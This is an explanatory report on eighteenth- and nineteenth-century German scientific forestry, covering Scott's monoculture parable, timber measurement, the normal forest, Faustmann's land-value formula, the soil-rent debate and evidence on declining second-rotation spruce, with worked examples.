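# German Scientific Forestry and the Lesson Drawn from It About Optimizing a Simplified Model

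## What was scientific forestry, and what story does James Scott tell about it?

Scientific forestry is a system of woodland management that German foresters and officials developed from about 1765. They measured the timber standing in a forest, worked out how fast it grew, and forecast future yields. They then planned felling a century or more ahead, setting each year's cut so that the supply would not run out. During the nineteenth century they also replanted on a large scale, often with a single species of conifer, and foresters in France, the United States and British India took the German model as their starting point.

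Many people outside forestry know this history from the political scientist James C. Scott, who opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with it and calls it a parable in the heading. In Scott's telling, officials reduced the forest to the timber they could count, replanted the real forest to match their tables, harvested one excellent crop, and then saw the next one falter. He later uses the same pattern to interpret Soviet collective farms, Brasília and forced villages in Tanzania.

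This report uses several forestry terms. A stand is a patch of trees that a forester manages as one unit. A monoculture, or pure stand, has trees of one species and, in this story, usually of one age. The rotation is the number of years from planting a stand to felling it. For German spruce that is roughly 80 to 120 years, so the forester who plants a stand almost never fells it. The increment is the volume of wood a stand adds in a year, in cubic metres per hectare. A site class rates how well a species grows on a given piece of land, and foresters usually determine it from the height of the trees at a given age.

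### Why officials wanted a forecast

Eighteenth-century Germany was divided into kingdoms, duchies and free cities, and forests were among a prince's largest assets. Heating, building, ironworks, glassmaking and shipyards all depended on wood, as Henry Lowood notes in "The Calculating Forester", a chapter in Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990). In many parts of Germany, coal did not replace wood as the main fuel until the middle of the nineteenth century. Lotz (2016), in *Debating the Future Prospects of Resource Supply*, points out that coastal regions could import timber, but it was too heavy to cart far overland, so a territory with no harbour or floatable river had to rely on its own woods.

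The officials who ran these assets were increasingly trained in cameral science, the study of how to manage a ruler's revenue, named after the *Kammer*, the chamber where a prince's advisers met. Two Prussian universities, Halle and Frankfurt an der Oder, introduced the subject in 1727. By the last third of the century it was well established across Germany and covered finance, public regulation, mining, agriculture and trade. Mathematics was a standard part of the course. To someone with this training, a forest was a source of income like a mine or a toll road, and the obvious question was how much it would bring in next year and the years after. Hardly anyone could answer it. Most foresters were primarily gamekeepers, and in Prussia many of the posts went to retired soldiers.

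The Seven Years' War (1756–63) made the matter urgent because it damaged forests widely just as rulers wanted more people and more industry. Officials in the Palatinate surveyed their forests between 1767 and 1776 and reported places so ruined that hardly a bird could fly from tree to tree. Rising wood prices kept people afraid of a fuel famine for the rest of the century.

Foresters wrote much of this history themselves, so it calls for some caution. In *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, Hölzl and Oosthoek describe a "classical" forest history that developed within the profession in the nineteenth century. One of its stock arguments was that over-exploitation had made scientific forestry necessary and that only trained experts could secure the wood supply. But according to Lotz, inland communities had been managing woods for a steady supply since the Middle Ages. The new science standardized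 that local knowledge, applied it mainly to producing timber and charcoal wood, and pushed out older uses such as pasture.

### From yearly plots to the standard tree

In the older method, foresters planned harvests by area. They estimated how many years the trees should grow, divided the forest into that many equal plots, and had one plot cut each year. With a growing period of 100 years and 1,000 hectares of woodland, they would cut 10 hectares a year and return to the first plot after cutting the last. The method assumed that equal areas yield equal amounts of wood.

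The assumption worked reasonably well for coppice, where foresters cut young stems every few years and let the stumps sprout again. It failed for tall timber, which was more profitable. The longer trees stand, the more the amount of wood varies between plots, and rough terrain and poor maps made even the size of the plots uncertain. In any case, the treasury wanted figures for the volume of lumber and firewood, which a plan in hectares did not provide.

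Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, counted trees instead. Lowood describes how Beckmann gave a team of assistants birch nails in several colours, one for each size of tree. The assistants walked side by side through the forest a few yards apart, all looking to the same side. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. At the end of the day they counted the nails left over. For example, an assistant who set out with 500 red nails and came back with 140 had marked 360 trees of the red class. Beckmann knew from experience roughly how much wood a tree of each class gave, so he could estimate the stock of timber by multiplying the number of trees in each class by that amount and adding the results.

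Bernd Bendix, who introduces the 2024 reprint of Beckmann's *Gegründete Versuche und Erfahrungen von der zu unsern Zeiten höchst nöthigen Holzsaat*, dates the first trial to 1743, in conifer woods on the Waldenburg estate, and describes pegs where Lowood describes nails. Beckmann was a hunter by training and taught himself forestry. He rejected natural regeneration altogether and wanted tall forest clear-felled and then sown. By his own account, he had been sowing woods around the town of Lichtenstein since 1723, twenty years before he first counted trees. In Scott's argument, by contrast, the remaking of the forest follows from measuring it.

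Mathematicians took over from there. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor who later ran the forest department at Ilmenau, proposed in the 1760s to treat a tree as a cone. With diameter *d* at the base and height *h*, the volume is

V = π d² h / 12

Most foresters of the time valued a tree in proportion to its diameter. Under Oettelt's formula, a trunk twice as thick as another of the same height holds four times as much wood, so the old rule badly undervalued big trees. Heinrich Wilhelm Döbel, a well-known writer on hunting and forestry, thought such precision was pointless because nobody measures wood the way they measure gold.

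People bought firewood by the stack, so foresters also had to work out how much of a stack was wood. Oettelt took a stack of cordwood measuring about 110 cubic feet, had it chopped into small pieces, measured them, and found that 14 to 18 cubic feet of the stack was air. Carl Wilhelm Hennert, who continued this work, poured water into a box of wood and subtracted the water's volume from the box's to find the volume of the wood, while Johann Hossfeld used sand instead of water.

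This work produced the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, an ideal tree of a given kind, size and age, constructed from measurements and geometry. Foresters listed its properties in "experience tables", which might give the amount of wood in a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil as a function of its height and girth. These tables generally ignored differences between regions. Heinrich Cotta, whose 1804 manual became the most widely read, distrusted treating trees as cones, because branches and crooked stems spoil the geometry, but he relied heavily on tables. He wanted assistants to study them until they could recall the right entry on seeing a tree. The head forester could then stay at his desk, estimate the wood in the whole forest from a few sample plots, and calculate its value in money.

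Cotta and Hossfeld defended this sampling by arguing that individual differences cancel out in the sum. This is true of random errors, and it saved a lot of labor. Hossfeld estimated that a full tree count could take one man several years, while a mathematician needed only a dozen or so careful observations. But errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a table based on trees that grew in one sort of soil will give wrong estimates everywhere at once if the soil changes.

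Foresters made these calculations to achieve sustained yield, in German *Nachhaltigkeit*. Georg Ludwig Hartig, the most dogmatic of the founders, stated this as a command to "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood". The word is older than scientific forestry. Writers usually trace it to a mining official, Hans Carl von Carlowitz, in 1713, but Warde, in *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011), finds it in the 1650s. Hartig's generation added a timetable, and one of his plans included a fold-out chart that extended to the twenty-first century. Later theorists developed the ideal of a "normal forest", with an equal area in every age class, and Faustmann's formula for choosing the rotation.

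### Scott's parable

All this measuring increased what Scott calls legibility, which is how far a distant authority can read, count and steer a place or a population from its records. He came to forests after asking why states keep trying to settle nomads. He concluded that a settled population with fixed surnames and mapped fields is easier to tax, conscript and police, and he saw the same process at work in scientific forestry.

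Scott starts with how rulers saw the woods before scientific forestry. "Exaggerating only slightly", he says, they saw the woods as a single number, the revenue from the timber that could be extracted each year. That number left out leaves for fodder, bark for tanning, resin, and most of the plants and animals. Foresters then calculated this revenue more exactly with Beckmann's nails, the standard tree and the tables. By looking only at commercial wood, they could take in a whole forest at once for the first time.

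Foresters then took the step Scott calls decisive and began making forests that were easier to count. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts in straight rows all at the same time. Such a forest took less skill to run, because a crew could follow a few written rules, and it produced the evenly sized logs that merchants liked. It was also well suited to experiments because so many variables were held constant. In the extreme case, an official would not have to visit the forest at all.

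The first crop of Norway spruce grew fast on the cleared ground, reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and earned so much that few owners went back to mixed forest. One crop could take eighty years to grow, so this success lasted longer than a forester's career. Problems appeared only after foresters had replanted the same ground with conifers. Growth then declined, and Scott quotes an estimate of 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. He uses the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the worst cases. He argues that the first spruce had been living off soil built up by the old mixed forest. Pure stands also fell more easily to storms and fed the insects that specialise in one kind of tree.

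Scott's story ends with German foresters trying to repair the damage. They hung nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees, raised ant colonies and put them in the woods for schoolchildren to look after, and reintroduced several species of spider. Scott saw this as an attempt to build a "virtual ecology" while still planting the single species that had caused the damage.

Scott's story makes two claims. The first is that simplification lets a state see. A table of standard trees is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about a forest. The second is that a state with enough power then reshapes what it is looking at until it resembles the table. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps that can remake the country they depict. For example, if the courts enforce a tax register that lists one owner per field, the register helps determine who owns the land. The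 damage in the story comes from this reshaping. Simplification alone need not harm anyone, since an official who keeps crude books on a mixed forest still has a mixed forest.

It also comes from an idea Scott develops only at the end of the book, mētis, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge that people acquire by experience in a particular place. He argues that formal plans depend on informal know-how that they neither record nor replace. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following the rulebook exactly. The parallel with the forest is looser than it looks, because the unrecorded part there was largely biological, such as fungi and beetles, rather than know-how. Some of what was lost was unknown to the villagers as well as to the foresters.

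### Scott's reservations and his sources

Scott hedges this account more than short retellings of it suggest. He says he is using the history of forestry "as a metaphor" for how powerful institutions know and handle things. He calls the perfectly regular forest a utopian dream that "was not and could not ever be realized", because storms, terrain and insects got in the way and neighbours kept grazing animals and taking firewood. He grants that virtually any analysis needs some abstraction and that it was hardly unusual for officials to focus on what their employer cared about. He also argues that simplification leads to full-scale disaster only when combined with an overconfident faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to impose it, and a society too weak to resist.

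Scott's remaining concession complicates his argument. He reports that many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden were already "severely degraded" by the late eighteenth century, and that foresters first chose spruce to restore overexploited woods. A few pages later, he describes spruce replacing "diverse old-growth forests" and drawing on the soil they had built up over time. Both could be true of different places. But a reader who remembers only the second passage will picture foresters felling a healthy wilderness, and Scott's text does not support that as a general account.

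"The state" in the parable is also a simplification. Hölzl and Oosthoek note that German forests came under one central administration only in the Nazi years and in communist East Germany. Before that, many governments and private owners made their own decisions.

Scott's chapter relies heavily on a few sources. His notes say he drew largely on Lowood for the eighteenth century, though the two accounts differ in places. Scott has Beckmann's men survey a carefully chosen sample plot using five size classes, whereas Lowood describes them walking the forest and noting every tree they pass. Scott presents "minimum diversity" as a watchword of the regulated forest, but in Lowood it is chiefly a rule for simplifying calculation by using standard trees and size classes instead of individual cases. Lowood discusses the planting of monocultures, which matters most to Scott's parable, only in a short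 epilogue. The epilogue supports Scott by saying that these forests turned the standard tree "from abstraction to reality", and it mentions that damage to monocultures stirred up opposition within Germany. Scott's notes also mention this opposition, and add that officials abroad tended to adopt the parts of German forestry that suited legibility and revenue.

The evidence for the failing second crop comes from a different source, the forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes. Plochmann was born in Nuremberg and held a post at the University of Munich, according to an interview from the Forest History Society (2022). The passage takes up two pages of his 52-page survey, *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), and Scott cites it as quoted in a later book, Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*. Scott says he confirmed the pattern with David Smith, a Yale authority on growing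 forests. A bracketed gloss in the quotation wrongly explains site classes as grades of timber quality. A drop of one site class actually means that spruce grows more slowly on that ground.

The nest boxes and ants come from Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which praised them as a promising alternative to pesticides. In another note, Scott says the results of a third rotation are not yet known for most present-day forests.

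Lowood's chapter ends with a very different verdict, quoting Franz Heske, who told American foresters in 1938 that a century of German management had turned depleted woods into "well-managed forests with steadily increasing yields". But thirty years later, Plochmann called the decline of pure spruce a well-known and frequently observed fact.

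## What exactly did the foresters try to maximize?

Hartig wanted the greatest constant volume of wood, while Heske praised yields that kept increasing. Neither phrase refers to money. German foresters in the nineteenth century pursued at least three different quantities: the volume of wood per year, the net income per year, and the return on the land after charging interest. The best age to fell a stand can differ considerably depending on which quantity is maximized. A yearly average gives a crop felled in 150 years the same weight as one felled tomorrow, but at 3 percent interest the later crop counts for about one percent as much.

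### The normal forest

To keep the volume constant, Hartig divided the rotation into periods, usually of twenty years, and assigned every stand to one of them so that each period would supply roughly the same amount of wood. This was laborious because it required forecasting the volume of individual stands up to a century ahead. Cotta began with a similar scheme in 1804 but had abandoned it by 1820. He allotted areas to the periods instead, used volume only as a rough check, and planned actual fellings for just the next ten years.

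Either way, the existing forest was an obstacle. If a forest has too many old stands and too few young ones, foresters can't cut the same volume every year and also fell each stand at its best age. So they worked out what a forest without this problem would look like. An Austrian tax official had the basic idea by 1788, and in 1826 the forestry teacher Johann Christian Hundeshagen proposed the model now known as the normal forest. Von Gadow (2001) writes in *Sustainable Forest Management* that a yield table and a rotation are enough to define it.

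In a hypothetical 8,000-hectare forest on an 80-year rotation, trees of each age from one to 80 years cover 100 hectares. Each year the foresters fell the oldest 100 hectares and replant them. If a stand of that age holds 700 m³ per hectare, they get 70,000 m³. Every other stand has meanwhile grown a year older, so another 100 hectares will be ready to fell the next year. The whole forest also grows by 70,000 m³ a year, so the foresters take exactly that year's growth and can do so indefinitely.

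They have to leave a great deal of wood standing to do it. If volume rose in a straight line with age, the average stand would hold half as much as the oldest, and the total would be

normal stock = ½ × rotation × yearly increment = ½ × 80 × 70,000 = 2,800,000 m³

That is forty years' worth of felling. The half is only approximate, because young trees add little usable wood. Recknagel's American manual, *The Theory and Practice of Working Plans*, recommends replacing the half with a constant calculated from the yield table, a refinement due to the Swiss researcher Flury. For white pine measured in sawn boards, the constant is about 0.40 on an 80-year rotation and 0.55 on a 140-year one.

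Real forests never match the model exactly, so foresters needed a rule for approaching it. Hundeshagen's was

yearly cut = normal cut × (actual stock / normal stock)

Suppose past overcutting has left the 8,000 hectares with only 2.1 million m³. The ratio is 0.75, so the cut drops to 52,500 m³. If the trees still add 70,000 m³ a year, the stock gains 17,500 m³ in the first year, and the cut rises along with it. Half the shortfall disappears in about 27 years. Carl Heyer preferred to set a deadline:

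yearly cut = yearly increment + (actual stock − normal stock) / years allowed

If the owner allows twenty years, the cut has to fall to 35,000 m³. An owner who needs a larger cut can allow more time.

These rules matter to Scott's story because they lower the cut when a forest grows badly, as long as someone keeps measuring the forest. Suppose growth falls permanently by a quarter, to 52,500 m³ a year. Under Hundeshagen's rule, the stock shrinks to 2.1 million m³ and the cut settles at 52,500 m³ a year. Following the rule keeps the foresters from stripping the forest, but it doesn't help them find out why growth fell or restore it.

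Repeated measurement also helps separate income from capital. In *Die Elemente der Wertsmehrung in der Waldwirtschaft* (1911), the Württemberg forester Dieterich used a simple identity in which growth over a period equals the wood felled plus the change in the standing stock. If foresters cut 90,000 m³ a year for ten years and the stock falls from 2.8 to 2.6 million m³, the forest has grown by only 70,000 m³ a year. The other 20,000 m³ a year came out of the stock, though in the felling figures alone it would look like a rise in productivity.

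The normal forest model requires stands with a definite age, but they can be beech or an even-aged mixture, so it doesn't require a monoculture. It excludes forests where foresters fell single trees and leave the rest. In those forests, von Gadow explains, stand age is undefined and the mean annual increment is not useful for measuring productivity. Foresters who wanted a forest to fit the calculation therefore had a reason to clear-fell and replant in blocks. Planting one species on uniform ground made the calculation even easier. The mathematics supports this part of Scott's argument better than the rest.

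### How long should the trees stand?

The normal forest works with any rotation, so foresters still had to choose one. To get the most wood, they should fell the trees when average growth per year peaks, because each extra year after that adds less than the average and pulls it down. The peak can come as early as 18 years, as in the pine plantations von Gadow describes in the American state of Georgia. Felling at that age minimizes the land needed to supply a pulp mill, though von Gadow adds that this rotation isn't necessarily the most economical.

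Suppose instead that the owner wants money. Let *p* be the price of a cubic metre after felling costs, *V(T)* the volume per hectare at age *T*, and *C* the cost of planting a hectare. The average net income per hectare per year is then

(*pV(T)* − *C*) / *T*

Foresters called this the forest rent. In a normal forest, it is also the income the owner receives each year, since one stand in every *T* is due for felling.

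Suppose, in a worked example that is also invented, that a hectare of spruce holds 280 m³ at 40 years, 500 at 60, 700 at 80 and 850 at 100. The price is 50 per m³ and planting costs 2,000. Average volume peaks at 80 years, at 8.75 m³ a year. Average net income also peaks at 80 years, at 412.50 a year, so the two objectives agree here. They can differ when the price varies with log size, which this example leaves out. Thick logs usually fetch more per cubic metre than thin ones, which favours waiting longer to maximize income.

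### Faustmann's formula

Neither average accounts for interest. An owner who plants bare land pays today and may wait eighty years for the income, while the same money could have earned interest in a bank. In 1849 the forester Martin Faustmann worked out how to value the land with that interest included, in an article later translated as *Calculation of the value which forest land and immature stands possess for forestry*.

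Assume that the owner will grow the same crop on the land for ever. Write *i* for the yearly interest rate as a decimal, so that 2 percent is 0.02. By the time the trees are *T* years old, the planting cost has grown with interest to *C*(1 + *i*)^*T*. Subtracting this from the timber sale gives the profit on one crop, valued on the day of felling:

*A* = *pV(T)* − *C*(1 + *i*)^*T*

The next crop brings the same profit *T* years later, and so does every crop after that. To find what they are all worth today, divide each profit by the interest that would build up before it arrives:

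*L* = *A* / (1 + *i*)^*T* + *A* / (1 + *i*)^(2*T*) + *A* / (1 + *i*)^(3*T*) + …

This is a geometric series, in which each term is the one before it divided by (1 + *i*)^*T*. It adds up to

*L* = (*pV(T)* − *C*(1 + *i*)^*T*) / ((1 + *i*)^*T* − 1)

Here *L* is the value of a hectare of bare land. Fuller versions add the income from thinnings and subtract yearly running costs.

With the spruce figures, a 60-year rotation and 2 percent interest, (1 + *i*)^*T* is about 3.281. The planting cost grows to about 6,562, the profit on one crop is 25,000 − 6,562 = 18,438, and the land is worth 18,438 / 2.281, or roughly 8,080. The other ages and interest rates work the same way:

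| Felling age | Average volume (m³ a year) | Average net income a year | Land value at 0.5% | Land value at 2% | Land value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.0 | 300 | 52,350 | 7,930 | **3,300** |
| 60 | 8.3 | 383 | 63,930 | **8,080** | 2,700 |
| 80 | **8.75** | **412.5** | **65,300** | 6,520 | 1,420 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 405 | 60,630 | 4,490 | 220 |

At an interest rate of 0.5 percent, the best of these four ages is 80 years, the same as for volume and income. At 2 percent it is 60, and at 3 percent it is 40. Only the interest rate changes, while the trees, the price and the planting cost stay the same. Raising the rate from 2 to 2.2 percent is enough to lower the best age from 60 to 40. With more ages to choose from, the best age would fall more gradually as the rate rose.

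A great deal therefore depended on the interest rate, which nobody could measure in a forest. Moog and Bösch (2013), in *Interest rates in the German forest valuation literature of the early nineteenth century*, describe the choice of rate as a lively subject decades before Faustmann. Foresters also disagreed about whether to use simple or compound interest. Cotta accepted compound interest in 1804, while Hartig was still using simple interest in 1812. At 3 percent, a debt of 1,000 grows over a century to 4,000 with simple interest and to about 19,200 with compound interest.

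Hossfeld had reached the same land value in 1805, before Faustmann. *From 1849 back to 1788* (Helmedag, 2018) points out that Faustmann took the rotation as given and wanted to know what the land was worth. Such a figure can be used to settle compensation when, for example, a flood makes the ground permanently unfit for trees. Others used the formula to choose a felling age, by looking for the rotation that makes *L* as large as possible.

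### If later crops grow worse

Faustmann's formula assumes that every crop is as good as the first. Suppose instead that in the spruce example the second and all later crops yield 25 percent less than the first, which is around the middle of the range Scott quotes.

At 2 percent interest and a felling age of 60 years, the first crop still brings in 25,000, but each later crop brings in 18,750. After the first felling, the land is worth about 5,340 instead of 8,080. Because that loss is sixty years away, discounting divides it by 3.281, and the value of the land today falls from roughly 8,080 to 7,250. A permanent loss of a quarter of the timber therefore reduces the objective by about 10 percent. The best of the four felling ages is still 60 years, so an owner would manage the first crop the same way whether or not they knew about the decline.

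The forest rent, by contrast, falls by 27 percent once the poorer crops have taken over. On the same 60-year rotation, average net income drops from 383 a year to 279.

The calculation can favour declining spruce even when the owner has an alternative that doesn't decline. Suppose a mixed stand costs the same to plant as pure spruce, and each of its crops yields 8 percent less than the first spruce crop. From the second crop onwards, the mixed stand brings in 23,000 per felling, against 18,750 from the spruce. Yet at 2 percent interest, land under the mixed stand is worth about 7,210 a hectare, slightly less than land under the declining spruce.

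The parable tends to treat two problems as one. The first is that the foresters wrongly believe later crops will match the first. Anyone calculating the greatest constant volume could make this mistake, even someone who planned as far ahead as Hartig, whose plans extended into the twenty-first century. Correcting the yield table would correct the plan. The second problem would remain even with an accurate yield table, because someone maximizing land value at 2 or 3 percent interest can know about the decline and still plant the spruce. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much weight the owner ought to give to people living in 120 years.

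### Forest rent against soil rent

German foresters called the return on the land the soil rent, and they argued about it for generations. Max Robert Pressler, a mathematics professor at the forest academy in Tharandt, near Dresden, started the dispute in 1859, when he began attacking the state forests for keeping trees far too long. He saw an old stand as capital, so if its value grew by 1 percent a year while money earned 3 percent, the owner was losing money by not cutting it.

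Johann Friedrich Judeich, who directed the academy, turned this into a working method. A forester calculates an "index percent" for each stand, the rate it is currently earning on the combined value of its timber and land, and fells the stand when this falls below the rate the owner demands. In the spruce example at 2 percent, the timber is worth 14,000 at age 40 and the land about 8,080. Over the next twenty years the two together earn 2.04 percent a year, so the forester leaves the stand to grow. Between 60 and 80 years they earn only 1.3 percent, so the forester fells it at 60. Judeich still divided the forest by area, and used the index percent to decide on individual stands within that framework.

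The defenders of the forest rent thought this was the wrong calculation for a state. A state already owns a whole forest of all ages, rather than bare land, and wants the largest income it can draw from it each year. They also distrusted compound interest over a century, since it depends on so many things nobody can know.

The 8,000-hectare forest earns 3.3 million a year on an 80-year rotation and about 3.07 million on a 60-year rotation, so someone who wants the highest yearly income would choose the longer one. But the shorter rotation needs about 800,000 m³ less standing timber, which the owner could sell for around 40 million. Compared with that sum, the extra 230,000 or so a year from the long rotation is a return of 0.6 percent. Pressler's supporters would call this absurdly low, which was reasonable by the standards of a private investor. It was also reasonable for a ministry to prefer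 the long rotation if it doubted it would ever reinvest the 40 million, because once the timber is gone the lower income is permanent.

Similar questions reached the German parliaments. Dieterich mentions disputes before 1911 in Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden over how much to cut and whether the states were keeping too much old timber. Dieterich thought the complaint that forestry still did not clearly separate capital from rent summed up the confusion.

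As the interest rate *i* approaches zero, Faustmann's formula gives the same best rotation as maximizing average income, which is why the 0.5 percent column above agrees with the forest rent. Helmedag argues that the forest rent is the right objective at any interest rate for a company running a normal forest, a rule he traces to a 1788 decree of the Austrian emperor Joseph II. In his example, with interest at 10 percent, Faustmann's rotation yields 165.9 a year and the forest-rent rotation yields 169.1.

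That comparison doesn't settle the matter because it takes the larger stock of timber as given. On Helmedag's growth curve, the longer rotation needs roughly 79 more units of wood standing on each hectare. Selling them and banking the money at 10 percent would bring in nearly 8 a year, more than twice what the owner gives up. The forest rent makes sense for an owner who can't or won't turn timber into other investments, but it doesn't prove in general that waiting is free. *The German struggle between the 'Bodenreinertragslehre' (land rent theory) and 'Waldreinertragslehre'* (Möhring, 2001) called the dispute a thing of the past, but Helmedag's paper returned to it seventeen years later.

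### Did soil rent fill Saxony with spruce?

Pressler and Judeich both worked in Saxony, where the state forests were mostly spruce. Saxony was also the only large state whose forest administration took soil rent seriously. From about 1860 its officials used it, at least as a corrective, in setting rotations and the yearly cut. The other large states mostly kept their older methods. Saxony's example alone doesn't show that compound interest gave Germany its spruce monocultures.

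The dates don't fit very well. Beckmann was sowing woods in Saxony from 1723, and Cotta began organizing the state forests in 1811, both long before Pressler wrote about soil rent. Spruce also does well under the rival objectives wherever it grows more saleable timber per year than beech. Counting interest strengthens the case for spruce, because it is usually ready to sell sooner, but an administration that cared only about yearly income would often have planted it anyway.

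Soil rent is more likely to have shortened the rotations. Dieterich reports official Saxon figures on the area felled each year. At the 1864–73 rate, foresters would have taken 116 years to cut the whole forest. This fell to 90 years in 1874–83 and 85 in 1884–93, with 80 considered normal. The drop from 116 to 85 years means they were felling over a third more land each year.

Even here, Pressler can't have been solely responsible for the faster felling. The timber stock rose as felling sped up, from about 152 m³ per hectare around 1849 to 189 around 1879, and then stayed level. Land in the poorest classes and bare gaps both became scarcer. Dieterich concluded that growth had increased and that the earlier forest had probably been too thin, or too uneven in age, for foresters to use its full increment. So part of the increase in felling came from a recovering forest coming into production.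 These figures are averages for all the state forests, though, and filling gaps can raise an average even if second crops do badly on particular sites, as foresters later measured in parts of Saxony.

Saxony's income doesn't show a clear advantage for soil rent either. Dieterich gives the average net income of four state forest administrations, in marks per hectare:

| State | 1850–59 | 1895–1904 | Increase |
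|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 5.40 | 16.80 | 3.1 times |
| Saxony | 19.40 | 48.10 | 2.5 times |
| Württemberg | 15.80 | 47.60 | 3.0 times |
| Baden | 17.90 | 43.90 | 2.5 times |

Saxony ranked first in the later period, but it had also ranked first before the state adopted soil rent, and Württemberg had nearly caught up. Baden is perhaps the most informative comparison. Its recorded stock grew from 218 to 280 m³ per hectare between 1862 and 1902, and Dieterich infers that its trees were getting older at felling while Saxony's were getting younger. Yet income rose by about the same factor in both states. The Baden inventories are uncertain because officials changed their method during the period, and a supporter of soil rent would object that the table deducts no charge for the standing timber. Still, states without the formula did about as well, and anyone who thinks it made Saxony rich has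 to explain why.

Customer demand is a more ordinary explanation for what the foresters planted. In *The Forester*, the British forester Nisbet (1905) attributed the unusually high profits of Anthonsthal and ten neighbouring Saxon forests mostly to the nearby market and the foresters' care in preparing wood for it. The forests had a near-monopoly on supplying 27 sawmills, 15 pulp and cellulose factories, 26 businesses dealing in pit props and building timber, and 20 cooperages, because other timber had to come a long way or across the Bohemian border. These buyers mainly wanted spruce, so a manager there could decide what to plant without a theory of interest.

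### What the formulas hold constant

In their standard form, all of these calculations assume that every future sale brings the current price, every future crop follows the same yield table, and every stand survives until its felling date.

The price assumption was badly wrong in the nineteenth century, but the error favoured the foresters. Dieterich found that higher prices per cubic metre accounted for more of the rise in Württemberg's income than larger volumes did, though volumes mattered more in Prussia and Saxony. He warned that foresters shouldn't take credit for most of forestry's success, because it had coincided with an exceptional boom in trade and industry. Foresters indirectly allowed for some of this. They expected forests to become more valuable, so they used a lower interest rate in their formulas than was customary in the country. The rate therefore combined a charge for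 waiting with a forecast of the timber market, and a reader who saw only "3 percent" couldn't tell the two apart.

Leaving out storms and pests is harder to excuse, since foresters knew about them from experience. A yield table lists the volume of stands that reached a given age, but gives little information about how many didn't. If a stand has just a 0.5 percent chance each year of being destroyed by storms or pests, about a third of stands will be gone before they are 80. When the loss is total, this risk has nearly the same effect on the best felling age as adding half a percentage point to the interest rate, which in the spruce example is enough to lower that age from 60 years to 40. If pure spruce is more exposed than a mixed stand, as Scott says, leaving out the risk also makes spruce look like a better choice than it is.

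The parable depends on the assumption that site quality stays the same from one crop to the next. Faustmann's formula uses a single term, *V(T)*, for every crop. Foresters could check this assumption only against existing stands. On an 80-year rotation, even the woods that Beckmann sowed in 1723 would have reached their second felling only in the 1880s, more than thirty years after Faustmann's article. In 1849 hardly anyone could have measured a mature second crop of planted spruce, so the second-crop figures in the yield tables had to come from first crops.

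## Did later crops of spruce really grow worse?

By the 1920s a second crop of planted spruce was already standing in some German districts, so foresters could see how it grew. This matters a great deal to Scott's parable, because he claims that the foresters not only sacrificed fodder, birds and soil life for timber but eventually did badly at growing timber too. If later crops grew as well as the first, the foresters may still have done harm, but they didn't fail at their own goal of growing timber.

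### Where the 20 to 30 percent comes from

In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* reports a drop of one or two site classes over two or three generations and gives the loss of volume as a percentage. Foresters determine the class from tree height and then look up the matching volume in a yield table, so the percentage restates the drop in class and doesn't independently confirm it. The passage names no plots, regions or dates.

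Few places in Germany could have had a third crop of spruce old enough to judge by 1968. If a crop had to be about 40 years old before a forester could grade it with any confidence, then even on 80-year rotations the first crop on that ground must have been planted by about 1770. Beckmann's part of Saxony had such places, but most of the large-scale replanting in Germany came in the nineteenth century, so "two or three generations" must mostly have meant two.

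Plochmann's own research was on other subjects. He told Maunder and Mason (1969), in *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann*, that he had qualified as a university teacher with work on the northern forests of Alberta, then spent a year touring North America and Asia to study foreign trees that Germany was growing. He did not oppose pure stands on principle. German foresters had been planting Douglas fir in small groups among beech and spruce as a precaution against unknown pests, but the firs outgrew their neighbours, stood above them "like little towers or chimneys", and blew down in storms. Plochmann now wanted large pure stands of Douglas fir, though he wanted Japanese larch mixed with beech to protect the soil. He said this a year after the book that Scott quotes, so his complaint about spruce probably concerned that species on German soils more than single-species forestry in general.

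Other specialists had been arguing about the matter for years. The forester Dušan Mlinšek opened a 1978 conference by recalling "lengthy debates" about monocultures on the European continent (proceedings published as *The Ecology of Even-Aged Forest Plantations*, Ford, Malcolm and Atterson 1979). He cited two examples, dating from 1958 and 1961, one on soil deterioration from the viewpoint of yield research and the other on how tree species affect the soil. Plochmann's "well-known fact" was therefore close to a question that specialists had disputed in the ten years before he wrote.

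### What Wiedemann reported from Saxony

The first serious evidence of a decline came from Saxony. Wiedemann (1925), *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen*, is a 190-page study written for the Saxon finance ministry. Its title refers to falling increment and stagnating growth in the state's spruce forests at middle and lower altitudes. The US Department of Agriculture had a translation by 1936, so English-speaking foresters could read about the problem well before Plochmann's survey.

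The forester Julian Evans reports in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly in the 1920s and showed symptoms of ill health. Foresters blamed insects that stripped the needles, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management. Evans locates the stands in "lower Saxony", which is easy to mistake for the state of Lower Saxony in north-western Germany, but Wiedemann worked in Saxony proper.

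The altitude matters because spruce is mainly a mountain tree in central Europe. *Changes of Tree and Stand Growth* (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2022) places the central European lowlands outside the natural range of Norway spruce. A somewhat drier or warmer decade makes little difference to growth near the middle of a species' range but can cut it sharply near the edge. Wiedemann's survey therefore covered the part of Saxony where spruce was most likely to grow poorly, and its results don't apply to spruce higher in the mountains.

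*Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review by Evans for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out that most comparisons between rotations began because people were already worried about yields or health. Managers whose replanted stands grew normally had little reason to measure them against the previous crop, so the older literature may overrepresent problem areas. Even an unbiased comparison was difficult, because few forests had continuous records from one rotation to the next, measuring conventions changed, and people lost track of where the old sample plots were.

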